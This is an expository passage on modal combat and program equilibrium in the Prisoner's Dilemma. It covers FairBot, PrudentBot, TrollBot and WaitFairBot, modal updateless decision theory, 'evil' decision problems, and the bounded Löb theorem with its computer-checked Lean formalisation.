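That stronger claim is false for some modal agents. One example is the agent X that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. X defects against DefectBot at every level. With K = 1, X's match against WaitFairBot goes as follows.

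| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WaitFairBot₁ against CooperateBot** | D | D | C | C | C | C |
| **X against WaitFairBot₁** | D | D | D | C | C | C |
| **WaitFairBot₁ against X** | D | D | D | D | D | D |

WaitFairBot₁ starts to cooperate with CooperateBot at level 2. From level 3 onwards, X no longer has a reason to defect, so it cooperates. But WaitFairBot₁ requires cooperation from level 1 onwards, and X was still defecting at level 1. WaitFairBot₁ therefore defects while X cooperates, and X gets 0. The same happens for every larger K, one level later each time.

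The side match against CooperateBot causes the problem. An agent of rank 0 consults no side matches, so once WaitFairBot settles on defecting against it, the agent faces the same moves as it would from DefectBot, and the stronger claim holds. The claim also holds for unexploitable agents of any rank, including PrudentBot, because they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. The result about mutual cooperation doesn't require the agent to be rank 0 or unexploitable.

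### The price of a counter-strategy

By definition, an unexploitable program gets at least 1 from every opponent, so a counter-strategy that defects against it leaves it with exactly 1. The rival gets 2 or 3, so the unexploitable program scores one or two points less than the rival. If the counter-strategy is also unexploitable, as WaitFairBot is, the rival cannot get 3 and the difference is exactly one point.

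Defecting can also lower the counter-strategy's own score. When it defects against an unexploitable program, that program defects too, and each gets 1. If the program would have cooperated with a cooperative opponent, both score one point less than they would have by cooperating. The following table shows what TrollBot and WaitFairBot score against four familiar programs, with FairBot for comparison.

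| | against FairBot | against PrudentBot | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **TrollBot** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **WaitFairBot** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Neither program scores higher than FairBot in any column, and each scores one point lower in two. WaitFairBot doesn't cooperate with its own copy, because both copies defect at level K. The program □¬p can also exploit TrollBot. (A counter-strategy to an exploitable program can be profitable. WaitFairBot₁ gets 3 from the agent that refutes the footnote, and the program that cooperates with everyone except CooperateBot gets 3 from CooperateBot.) These weaknesses give players a reason not to submit such opponents, but the theorem concerns every opponent that a player could submit.

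### Earlier results on Turing machines

Economists had reached related conclusions about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, Anderlini (1990) considered machines that receive all the relevant information about a game and then play it. He proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even if we consider only economically optimising machines. He attributed this to the fact that no machine can always decide whether another player is rational.

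The game of matching pennies illustrates why such a limit exists. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose machine M tries to match. Its opponent can run M on the opponent's own source code, wait for the answer, and show the other side, so M either loses or never plays.

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, though, DefectBot always makes the correct reply to its opponent's move, since defecting earns a point more whatever that move is. A limit on predicting moves therefore can't explain why programs fail there. Anyone can work out exactly what DefectBot and TrollBot will do, but no program can be best against both, because TrollBot rewards cooperating with DefectBot, which loses a point.

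The computational difficulty returns in repeated games. If players may use only finite automata, which are machines with fixed memory, every strategy has a best response that is also an automaton. A Turing machine can always find that best response, but there may be no automaton that can. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame concluded that letting the players themselves be Turing machines does not remove the problem.

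Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, models two players who use computable algorithms that are common knowledge. He shows that players can act rationally within a natural class of solvable games if their opponents' algorithms are also rational, and that the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rationality is also possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain requires a different algorithm, so no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

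Barasz and colleagues say their obstacles echo those of Anderlini and Canning. WaitFairBot fits Canning's pattern well. If the possible opponents are DefectBot and the WaitFairBots numbered 0 to K, the FairBot that uses PA+(K+1) is best against all of them. It gets 1 from DefectBot and 2 from each WaitFairBot, which is the most any program can get. But it is no longer best once WaitFairBot number K+1 is added, because cooperating with that one too requires a FairBot that uses at least PA+(K+2).

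## Is there a weaker sense in which a strategy can be the best?

Game theorists rarely expect a strategy to be best against every opponent, and they have several weaker standards. Barasz and colleagues left it as an open problem whether any natural standard works for modal agents. A standard is useful only if some programs meet it and others don't.

### Not being dominated

A program X *dominates* Y if X scores at least as high as Y against every opponent and higher against at least one. Submitting a dominated program would be foolish, so one might look for the programs that no other program dominates.

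PrudentBot does not dominate FairBot, although some introductions to modal combat claim that it does. It does at least as well as FairBot against FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, but not against the opponent with the formula □r, where r stands for "the other player cooperates with CooperateBot". This opponent cooperates with FairBot, which gets 2, and defects against PrudentBot, which gets 1.

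The same thing happens with any two modal agents that make different moves against some third one, because each of them then has an opponent that cooperates with it and defects against the other. That leaves pairs like DefectBot and □⊥, which both always defect but differ in what PA can prove about them. The calculation by levels covers these too. Suppose that at level n, X plays C against some agent W while Y plays D, even if they agree later. Write q for "the opponent cooperates with W" and consider the agent with the formula

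□(□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ → q)

The condition before the arrow holds only at level n, so this agent's action depends only on the level where X and Y differ. It cooperates with X and defects against Y. Replacing q with ¬q gives an agent that does the opposite. If X and Y agree at every level against every modal agent, no modal opponent can treat them differently, so they always get the same score.

So no modal agent dominates any other, and every modal agent, even CooperateBot, meets the standard of being undominated. The same is true of arbitrary programs, since an opponent can cooperate with one source code and defect against all others.

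### The best worst case

The unexploitable programs are exactly those with the highest worst-case score. An unexploitable program never scores below 1, while an exploitable one can score 0, and no program can guarantee more than 1 because its opponent could be DefectBot.

This standard excludes some programs, including CooperateBot, CupodBot and TrollBot, but it admits DefectBot along with FairBot and PrudentBot. We could also require a program to cooperate with a copy of itself, which removes DefectBot but still leaves a FairBot for every system PA+n.

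Whether a program is unexploitable also depends on which opponents are allowed. JustBot is safe from modal agents but not from a program that recognises FairBot's source code. FairBot is safe in both settings, because it looks for a proof about the opponent's move against FairBot itself.

Against arbitrary programs, PrudentBot can also miss out on a point without being exploited. Suppose an opponent defects if it reads DefectBot's exact source code and cooperates with every other program. This opponent is CooperateBot with one exception, which is enough to pass PrudentBot's second test. PrudentBot therefore cooperates and gets 2 points, when it would have gotten 3 by defecting.

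### Being in equilibrium

The payoffs determine completely which pairs of programs are in equilibrium. There are three cases:

- *Both cooperate.* Each player gets 2 and could gain only by getting 3. The pair is an equilibrium if and only if both programs are unexploitable.
- *Both defect.* Each player gets 1. Any program that gets an opponent to cooperate scores at least 2, so the pair is an equilibrium if and only if neither program ever cooperates with anyone.
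- *One cooperates and the other defects.* The cooperator gets 0 and could have had at least 1 with DefectBot, so this is never an equilibrium.

The first case includes FairBot with FairBot, FairBot with PrudentBot, and infinitely many other pairs, while the second includes DefectBot with DefectBot. Nothing dominates DefectBot, so discarding equilibria that contain a dominated strategy, as game theorists often do, doesn't narrow the choice here. For example, DefectBot scores 3 points against the reverse of TrollBot, while FairBot scores only 1.

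We could discard the second case because both players do worse in it. A player still wouldn't know what to submit, since equilibrium is a property of pairs. PrudentBot(0, 1) and PrudentBot(1, 2) are each in equilibrium with their own copy, but they defect against each other, so players who choose different equilibria get only 1 each. Duclaux and colleagues point out more generally that the existence of cooperative equilibria doesn't explain how players come to coordinate on one, and they look for the explanation in evolving populations.

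### The best average score

A player who knows the possible opponents and how likely each one is can choose the program with the highest expected score. If the list of opponents is finite, such a program always exists. Each match has only four possible scores, so programs can achieve only finitely many combinations of scores, and at least one of these gives the highest expected score.

But the best program depends on how likely each opponent is. Suppose the opponent is TrollBot with probability t and DefectBot otherwise. A program that defects against DefectBot averages at most 1. The program □¬p cooperates when its opponent provably defects against it, so it gets 0 against DefectBot, which gets 3. It gets 3 against TrollBot, for an average of 3t. No program can average more than the larger of 1 and 3t, so something like FairBot is best if t is below one third, and □¬p is best if t is above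 one third.

The choice between FairBot and PrudentBot depends in the same way on how likely each opponent is. PrudentBot scores one point more than FairBot against CooperateBot and one point less against the opponent □r. If the two programs score the same against every other opponent, PrudentBot is the better choice exactly when CooperateBot is more common than □r.

With infinitely many possible opponents, there may be no best program. Suppose DefectBot and every WaitFairBot each have some chance of appearing. Strengthening FairBot's proof system by one step gets one more WaitFairBot to cooperate, so each FairBot has a slightly higher average payoff than the one before. No modal agent reaches the limit of these averages, because it would have to defect against DefectBot and cooperate with every WaitFairBot.

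For some lists of possible opponents, a program can be best whatever the odds of meeting each one. If the only possible opponents are CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, then PrudentBot gets 3, 1, 2 and 2, the most any program can get from each. Barasz and colleagues rely on such a list when they call PrudentBot "good enough" for the modal agents one might expect to meet. They think some opponents are bound to ignore predictions about others, like CooperateBot, and some to use them sensibly, like FairBot, but that one shouldn't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. They wanted to make this reasoning formal but did not see how.

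### Would anyone submit a TrollBot?

A program that makes a threat can be worth submitting if the opponent sees the threat before choosing a program. TrollBot never outscored FairBot against the four familiar opponents, but that comparison keeps the opponent's program fixed.

For example, an owner might enter three programs, one of which is DefectBot, and a rival sees all three before submitting a single program to play against each of them. The owner's other two entries can be FairBots or a more careful kind of TrollBot, with the formula □p ∧ □q. This TrollBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with both it and DefectBot, so □¬p can't exploit it.

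| The owner's other two entries | The rival submits | Rival's total | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| two FairBots | PrudentBot | 5 | 5 |
| two careful TrollBots | PrudentBot | 3 | 3 |
| two careful TrollBots | CooperateBot | 4 | 7 |

When DefectBot is paired with the two FairBots, the rival can do no better than PrudentBot, which earns 1 point from DefectBot and 2 from each FairBot. When DefectBot is paired with the careful TrollBots instead, a rival that defects against DefectBot earns 1 point from each of the three programs, for a total of 3. A rival that cooperates with all three earns nothing from DefectBot but 2 points from each TrollBot, for a total of 4. The rival's best reply is therefore to cooperate with DefectBot, which earns DefectBot 3 points and raises the owner's total from 5 to 7.

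The threat depends on the order of play. If the rival has already committed to PrudentBot, the owner loses 2 points by entering the careful TrollBots. The last row is not an equilibrium, because if the rival submits CooperateBot, the owner would do better to enter three DefectBots and score 9 points. So the threat isn't stable when everyone submits at the same time, as in modal combat. Barasz and colleagues may be right that punishing programs do not arise *naturally*, but someone who can commit in public and has an interest in another match might well write one.

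### A decision with only one player

So far, the obstacle to a best strategy has been opponents that respond to a player's program. We might hope to find a best strategy if we replace the opponent with a fixed problem. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT) proposes that an agent facing such a problem choose by considering what follows from each possible output of its own program. Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved that FairBot cooperates with itself, formalized UDT in modal logic.

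*Modal UDT* goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the available actions and looks for a proof of "if I take this action, I get this outcome". It takes the first action for which such a proof exists. If there is no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

Once the program finds a proof of such an implication, it takes the action, so the first half is true and the implication can't hold merely because that half is false. If the proof system is sound, the outcome in the second half therefore occurs.

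Suppose going left yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while going right yields 5. Going left is better, but PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that going left yields 10. It can prove that going right yields 5, so modal UDT goes right. If modal UDT searches for proofs in PA+1 instead, it finds a proof that going left yields 10 and goes left.

This problem is fair in the sense that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. A problem is *provably extensional* if GL, the logic of provability, proves that it is fair in this sense. A problem meets this condition if its formulas mention the agent's action only outside boxes, because the outcome then depends on what the agent does and not on what PA can prove about it.

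In November 2014 Benja Fallenstein, one of the co-authors of Barasz and colleagues, showed that modal UDT does as well as any agent could on every provably extensional problem, provided that it uses a strong enough proof system for that problem. At first the system needed a specially chosen true axiom. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that a consistency axiom is always enough, so the system can be PA+n for some n. The argument has three steps:

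1. Each action leads to one particular outcome, whoever takes it. The sentences that state these outcomes contain only ⊥, connectives and boxes, so for a large enough n, PA+n decides all of them.
2. Let the best outcome that any action leads to be j, and let i be an action that leads to it. PA+n proves "if I take i, I get j", so the search ends there at the latest.
3. If the search ends earlier, it has found a proof of some outcome at least as good as j. PA+n is sound, so the program really gets that outcome, and no outcome better than j is available.

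### "Evil" decision problems

The theorem guarantees a large enough n for each problem, but no single n is large enough for every problem. A LessWrong contributor argued the second point informally, and Fallenstein formalised the argument.

For any decision theory T, there is an "evil" problem that gives an agent the second-best outcome if it takes the same action as T would in that problem, and the best outcome if it takes any other action. The fixed-point theorem lets the problem refer to T's behaviour in the problem itself. T therefore gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always takes some other action gets the best one. The problem is still provably extensional, because the outcome depends only on the action the agent takes.

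Modal UDT with PA+n therefore does badly on its own evil problem. Modal UDT with some larger n does well on that problem but badly on its own evil problem. FairBots and WaitFairBots follow the same pattern.

The rival need not compute anything, because it can be a program with a fixed action. This answers a commenter's objection that the rival wins only by computing for longer, since it has to work out what T does. But whoever chose that program needed to know something that T's proof system couldn't prove. Fallenstein later made this precise by proving that, on any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as a given competitor if UDT's proof system can prove which action the competitor takes and what outcome results. By extensionality, UDT can then prove that it would get the same outcome by taking the same action, so its search ends with that outcome or a better one.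 On UDT's own evil problem, the competitor's action is easy to prove, but the resulting outcome is not.

This is a reasonable standard for a single player, but a program that meets it does only as well as the rivals whose results it can verify.

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a version without modal logic. An agent may take one of two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box is empty if decision theory X permits taking it and contains $2,000 otherwise. If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If X recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If X permits both, the opaque box is empty, and taking the transparent box for certain is at least as good as anything X permits.

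Skalse finds no obvious reason to exclude the problem as unfair, since the boxes are the same for everyone and whoever fills them needn't know which theory the agent follows. A more promising objection is that followers of X and followers of a rival theory know different things about what they will do, so they don't face the same problem. But that would also rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, where a predictor fills a box based on what it expects the agent to choose.

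Another reply is that X is right to recommend the transparent box, because if it had recommended the opaque one, that box would have been empty and X's followers would have got nothing. This compares X with a version of itself that makes a different recommendation, instead of with another theory. That may be the right comparison for an agent that can't become a different agent. It doesn't help in modal combat, where each player chooses which program to submit and so cares whether another program would have scored higher.

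### When the problem predicts the agent

The theorem about modal UDT covers only problems whose outcome depends on what an agent does, whereas FairBot responds to what PA can *prove* the agent does. LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, found two simple problems that also depend on what PA can prove, and no modal decision theory can solve both. In each problem, an agent goes left or right.

- Problem L has a good outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent goes left.
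- Problem R has a good outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent goes right.

Each problem is easy by itself, since an agent that always goes left solves L and an agent that always goes right solves R. A modal decision theory may adapt its action to the problem, but its formula mentions the outcome only inside boxes. Here is why it fails at one of them:

1. At level 0 every box holds, so the theory takes the same action in both problems.
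2. If that action is left, then "the agent goes right" is false at level 0 in problem R. The box in problem R is false at every later level, and the outcome is bad.
3. If the action is right, the same thing happens in problem L.

If PA proved that the theory goes left in L and right in R, it would prove that the theory acts differently in the two problems. But PA also proves that if PA is inconsistent, the theory acts the same way in both. PA would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible.

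Modal UDT, using PA and trying left before right, does the following:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Action in problem L** | left | left | left | left | left |
| **Outcome of problem L** | good | good | good | good | good |
| **Action in problem R** | left | left | right | right | right |
| **Outcome of problem R** | good | bad | bad | bad | bad |

In problem R it goes right, the action the problem rewards, but it still gets the bad outcome because PA can't prove that it goes right.

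If left means cooperating and right means defecting, the two problems are matches in modal combat. A good outcome in L means that FairBot cooperates, and a good outcome in R means that □¬p cooperates. So no modal agent can get both to cooperate. DefectBot scores 3 against □¬p but 1 against FairBot, and CooperateBot scores 2 against FairBot but 0 against □¬p.

This conflict comes from the modal framework, whereas no halting program can avoid the one between DefectBot and TrollBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code gets 2 from FairBot and 3 from □¬p, the most any program can get from each.

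The calculation by levels shows that the pair remains unsolvable even if the problems use a stronger system than PA to predict the agent, although a comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests otherwise. If the predictor uses PA+m, its box holds in both problems up to and including level m, whatever the agent does. The agent therefore cannot distinguish the problems and takes the same action in both at level m. That is the first level the predictor checks, so the agent fails one of the problems as before.

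Prediction can also defeat modal UDT in a problem where all agents that take the same action do in fact get the same outcome. Suppose an agent gets 5 for going right and 10 for going left, except that going left gets it 0 if PA proves that it does *not* go left. Because PA is sound, this exception never applies to an agent that goes left, so an agent that always goes left gets 10. But modal UDT goes right and gets 5, because to choose left it would have to prove that the exception doesn't apply, and PA can't prove that. Having modal UDT use PA+1 solves this problem, but the difficulty returns if the predictor also uses PA+1.

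*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* tests a version of UDT that moves to a stronger system after each failed search. If the predictor's system is stronger than all the systems UDT uses, an agent that always takes the same action still does better than UDT.

LaVictoire later concluded that modal combat probably has no deeply useful notion of optimality. He came to see it as a way to study and illustrate a few basic ideas in decision theory, and did most of his further thinking about the subject with *logical inductors*, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them over time. He found that these algorithms allow more than provability logic does.

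## Can programs with limited time cooperate in this way?

FairBot's search never ends if the proof it looks for doesn't exist. *Bounded FairBot* reads only the proofs of at most k symbols, where k is a number in its code. Let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". (The subscript limits the length of a proof, whereas the superscript in □ⁿ counts boxes.) Bounded FairBot with budget k, or FairBotₖ, follows the rule

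FairBotₖ(X) = C ↔ □ₖ[X(FairBotₖ) = C]

Only finitely many strings have k symbols or fewer, so the search always ends. FairBotₖ is unexploitable at every k because a sound system proves no false statements. It defects against DefectBot at every k, and it cooperates with CooperateBot only when k is large enough to fit the proof that CooperateBot cooperates.

The match between two copies is harder to predict. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof about the other, and both searches are now limited. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none got it right at first. They either expected both programs to reach their limits and defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that it would be better for both.

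*AI cooperation in practice*, by Cousin it on the LessWrong wiki, describes a version of the puzzle with one program. The program searches all proofs up to a fixed length for one that the program itself returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. Cousin it expects the program to return 1.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

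Löb's theorem turns a proof of □φ → φ into a proof of φ, but it doesn't limit the length of the second proof. FairBotₖ needs a proof of at most k symbols. In 2016, Critch proved a version of the theorem that does limit this length, and published it in a journal in 2019.

Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough, in a sense explained below. Suppose that the proof system proves this sentence:

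*For every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k).*

Then there is a number k̂ for which the system also proves this one:

*For every k greater than k̂, p(k).*

In both the theorem's assumption and its conclusion, "for every k" is part of the statement being proved, so a single proof covers every k. Separate proofs for k = 1, k = 2 and so on would not be enough, because they might get longer and longer. To get p(1,000,000) from the proof of the conclusion, one adds a few lines that put 1,000,000 in place of k. That number has only 20 binary digits, so the extra lines are short. For large k, the proof of p(k) is therefore much shorter than k.

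Critch makes several assumptions about the proof system:

- It can express every computable function, as PA can.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols. The usual notation of PA writes 5 as SSSSS0, so merely mentioning k would use up a budget of k symbols.
- It allows abbreviations, so that a proof doesn't have to repeat long expressions.
- If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove *that* in at most E(n) symbols, for some computable function E. The function f has to grow faster than E applied to any multiple of log k.

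Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practice, because checking a proof takes about as long as reading it.

The argument follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem, but with bounds on proof length. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k). For example, if f(k) = k and E(n) is proportional to n, then g(k) = √k works. Let ψ(k) be a sentence that amounts to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".

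1. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. The system can prove this fact in at most E(g(k)) symbols. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k), with a length of about g(k) + E(g(k)) plus some multiple of log k.
2. For large k, that total is below f(k). By the hypothesis of the theorem, p(k) then holds. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, p(k) follows, and this is what ψ(k) states. We have proved ψ(k) for all large k.
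3. Steps 1 and 2 are a single proof of fixed length. Applying it to one particular k adds about log k symbols, and for large k the result has fewer than g(k) symbols. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and p(k) follows by step 2.

The phrase "for large k" occurs several times, and k̂ is a number beyond which all of these comparisons hold.

Let p(k) be the sentence that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy, and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. This implication follows from the code in the same way for every k, so a single proof covers all cases. By the theorem, FairBotₖ therefore cooperates with its copy for every k above k̂. If k is too small for any proof, both copies defect.

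Critch also covers programs with different code and different budgets. Writing the name of FairBotₙ takes about log n symbols, so a proof of at most m symbols cannot mention FairBotₙ if n is far above 2ᵐ. Critch therefore lets a program with parameter m search proofs of up to m + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of its opponent's code. Suppose two such programs each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other does. If G grows fast enough, they cooperate with each other whenever both their parameters are above some threshold. If E is proportional to length, Critch's condition permits a modest G, such as G(ℓ) = 7ℓ².

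### How large must k be?

Nobody has computed a usable value for the threshold. Levine poses as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of φ can need if □φ → φ has a proof of k symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how large a proof limit is enough for cooperation, whereas the current argument shows only that some limit is enough. He suggests starting with an explicit threshold for two copies of bounded FairBot. A more modest start would be a weak proof system and two given programs, for which a computer could find the smallest k that leads to cooperation.

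Levine mentions two ingredients for an explicit threshold. The first is that the proof system must itself prove the comparisons of growth rates in Critch's argument. The second is "the repaired cooperation argument", but Levine does not explain what needed repair and refers readers to an online repository for the context. Critch's 2016 proof for programs with different budgets does have a gap. Critch states a rule that if the system proves that a general statement has a short proof, it also proves that each instance has one. The argument then assumes that the system can prove this implication itself, which is a stronger claim. Filling this gap may or may not be the repair that Levine means. The proof for two copies of the same program doesn't use that step.

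Duclaux and colleagues also gave a computer-checked proof for that match. They proved the bounded theorem and the cooperation of two copies for one fully specified proof system, S. It consists of Peano Arithmetic plus two symbols for the moves, C and D, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

For S they could prove a bound on E instead of assuming one. Their bound, a polynomial of degree 16, is much weaker than Critch's estimate. It is still good enough because the argument applies E only to proofs whose length is some power of log k. But it would give a very large budget, since even without constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 2¹⁰⁸, or 3 × 10³². The true threshold could be far lower.

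Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, building on the library by Saitou and Noguchi. The code is about 159,000 lines long, with 96,000 for the bound on E. The authors designed the definitions and theorems, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months. Lean checks every step regardless of who wrote it, but it can't check that a definition captures what its authors meant. The authors therefore list the ten definitions on which everything else depends, for readers to inspect.

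### FairBot against CupodBot by symmetry

With unlimited searches, FairBot defects against CupodBot because PA never proves that a proof does not exist. That argument fails for bounded programs, because if CupodBot finds no proof of at most k symbols, PA can prove this by checking every string up to that length. FairBotₖ might then find a proof that CupodBot's search fails, and cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) included this match among ten open problems about such programs in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*.

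Duclaux and colleagues settled it for S with a symmetry argument:

1. Take any proof in S and exchange C and D throughout. The axioms of PA don't mention the moves, and S includes the extra axiom in both orders, so the result is again a proof. It has exactly as many symbols as before.
2. Exchange C and D in the code of bounded FairBot, and the result is bounded CupodBot with the same k. By step 1, the search of the original program succeeds exactly when the search of the exchanged program does.
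3. Now exchange C and D in both programs in the match. FairBot becomes CupodBot and CupodBot becomes FairBot, so the same two programs meet again, but every move has changed. This is only possible if the two make opposite moves.
4. FairBot is unexploitable, so it cannot be the one that cooperates. FairBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds at every k, whereas the result for two FairBots holds only once k is large enough. It holds for very small k because neither program finds any proof, so each makes its default move.

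The argument needs a proof system that treats the two moves alike. If a system defined C as 1 and D as 0, swapping them could change the length of a proof, and a search that had narrowly succeeded might then narrowly fail. The theorem therefore covers S but not every way of measuring proof length.

The same paper corrects an example in the work of Critch and colleagues. DIMCID is a program that defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. It defects against every program once k is large enough, including CooperateBot, with which Critch and colleagues stated that it cooperates. Let p be the sentence that DIMCID defects and q the sentence that its opponent does. DIMCID looks for a proof of ¬p → q. A proof of p would also give a proof of ¬p → q, because an implication with a false first half is true, and DIMCID would find that proof and defect. So S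 proves that p holds if p has a short enough proof, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem yields p, whatever the opponent does. SharkBot has a similar weakness. The correction also settles another of the open problems, since bounded FairBot and DIMCID must both defect against each other.

### Proving that a search has failed

Many results about modal agents depend on one program proving that another's search for a proof fails. For unlimited searches, this takes a stronger system, such as PA+1. When the search is limited to proofs of a certain length, S can prove every such failure by checking all the candidates, but that proof is enormously long. It is an open question whether a short proof exists, and in particular whether k symbols are enough to prove that a k-symbol search fails.

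They are not always enough, as Duclaux and colleagues show with a program called AntiBot. AntiBot searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that AntiBot defects against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects.

If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. S is sound, so the search fails and AntiBot defects against its own copy. S can prove that it defects, but only with more than k symbols, because the search would have found any shorter proof.

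AntiBot is contrived, but the same difficulty arises in matches that look simple. One example is a match between FairBotₖ and a program that cooperates unless it finds a k-symbol proof that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot's. This program cooperates with FairBotₖ, because FairBotₖ's code differs from CupodBot's. To cooperate in return, FairBotₖ must prove within k symbols that the program cooperates, which requires proving that the program's search fails. S can quickly prove that the two pieces of code differ, so a k-symbol proof that they are identical would produce a contradiction in slightly more than k symbols. Ruling out such a proof is therefore much like proving that S has no contradiction of about that length.

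This leads to what Duclaux and colleagues call the *bounded consistency problem*. For each number n, S proves that none of its proofs of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. The problem is to find the length of the shortest proof of this statement. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length must be at least some fixed positive power of n. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result on whether about n symbols are enough.

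They prove a link in one direction. If FairBotₖ's search succeeds in this match, then S can prove, in barely more than k symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction up to nearly k symbols long. So if someone showed that ruling out contradictions up to length n takes a proof of, say, at least 2n symbols, FairBotₖ's search would fail for all large k. FairBotₖ would then defect against a cooperator and get 3, whereas it gets 2 if the search succeeds and both cooperate.

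Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome of 69 of the 78 possible pairings of their twelve main programs, counting each program's match with its own copy. The other nine depend on questions of this kind. One of them is the match between CupodBot and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This match was another of the open problems, and three outcomes remain possible. For their experiments with populations, Duclaux and colleagues assume that the short proofs don't exist, and then repeat the analysis on the opposite assumption.

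### A PrudentBot with one budget

PrudentBot uses PA+1 to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Critch and colleagues asked for a bounded version, and Duclaux and colleagues consider the obvious one. It cooperates with X if and only if there are proofs in S, each of at most k symbols, that

1. X cooperates with it, and
2. X defects against DefectBot.

It is certain to be unexploitable, because of the first test, and to get 3 from CooperateBot, which fails the second test at every k.

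Bounded PrudentBot's second test, which looks for a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, is hard to complete when the opponent is FairBotₖ. FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none. S has a short proof that DefectBot defects, so if that search succeeded, S would prove a contradiction in little more than k symbols. To show that FairBotₖ defects, bounded PrudentBot therefore needs to prove within k symbols that S has no contradiction of about k symbols, which is the bounded consistency problem again. The same problem arises when bounded PrudentBot plays its own copy, because the copy also defects against DefectBot only after a failed search.

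The table shows what is settled for large k, with the row program's payoffs.

| | against bounded FairBot | against bounded PrudentBot | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bounded FairBot** | 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bounded PrudentBot** | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the short consistency proofs don't exist, bounded PrudentBot defects against all fourteen programs for which Duclaux and colleagues calculated its move, and it gets the same score as DefectBot in this table. If its second test succeeds wherever that is still possible, it cooperates with four of the fourteen, including FairBotₖ and a copy of itself.

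Barasz and colleagues said that all their theorems have versions for bounded searches, and Critch expected the other agents of the 2014 paper to have bounded counterparts too. This was right for FairBot, but for PrudentBot it seems to depend on whether both tests must share a budget.

### A larger budget for the second test

Duclaux and colleagues write that bounded programs have no stronger system to move to, "only a larger budget". They prove nothing about a PrudentBot with two budgets, but Critch's theorem is enough to show that a second budget helps. The first test keeps its budget of k symbols, and the second gets L(k) symbols, enough to write out a check of every possible proof of up to k symbols. The match against FairBotₖ then goes as follows.

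1. S can prove, with one argument for all k, that the second test succeeds. There are two cases. If there is no k-symbol proof that DefectBot cooperates with FairBotₖ, the exhaustive check shows this, and so proves that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot. If there is such a proof, S contradicts itself, and every short sentence has a proof only a little longer than k. In both cases FairBotₖ's defection has a proof of at most L(k) symbols.
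2. S therefore proves that PrudentBot cooperates if there is a k-symbol proof that FairBotₖ cooperates with it. For this match, PrudentBot's rule is now the same as FairBot's.
3. The bounded version of Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence that both programs cooperate, gives mutual cooperation for all large k. (Setting f(k) to k/2 leaves enough room to split a joint proof into a proof for each program.)

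The first step succeeds because S doesn't have to prove which case holds. S has a short proof that a long proof exists, and PrudentBot's larger budget is enough to find the long one. The same argument works for two copies of this PrudentBot, since each defects against DefectBot as soon as its k-symbol search fails.

So PrudentBot has a bounded version that behaves as intended, but it requires a lot of computation. The number of strings to check grows exponentially with k, so L(k) does too, and PrudentBot must then search through all proofs of that length. A smaller second budget might be enough if consistency has short proofs.

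The second budget also has to suit the opponent. If FairBot's budget is much larger than k, L(k) may be too small for a proof that FairBot's search fails. A similar condition applies to PrudentBots that use different proof systems.

### Running the opponent instead

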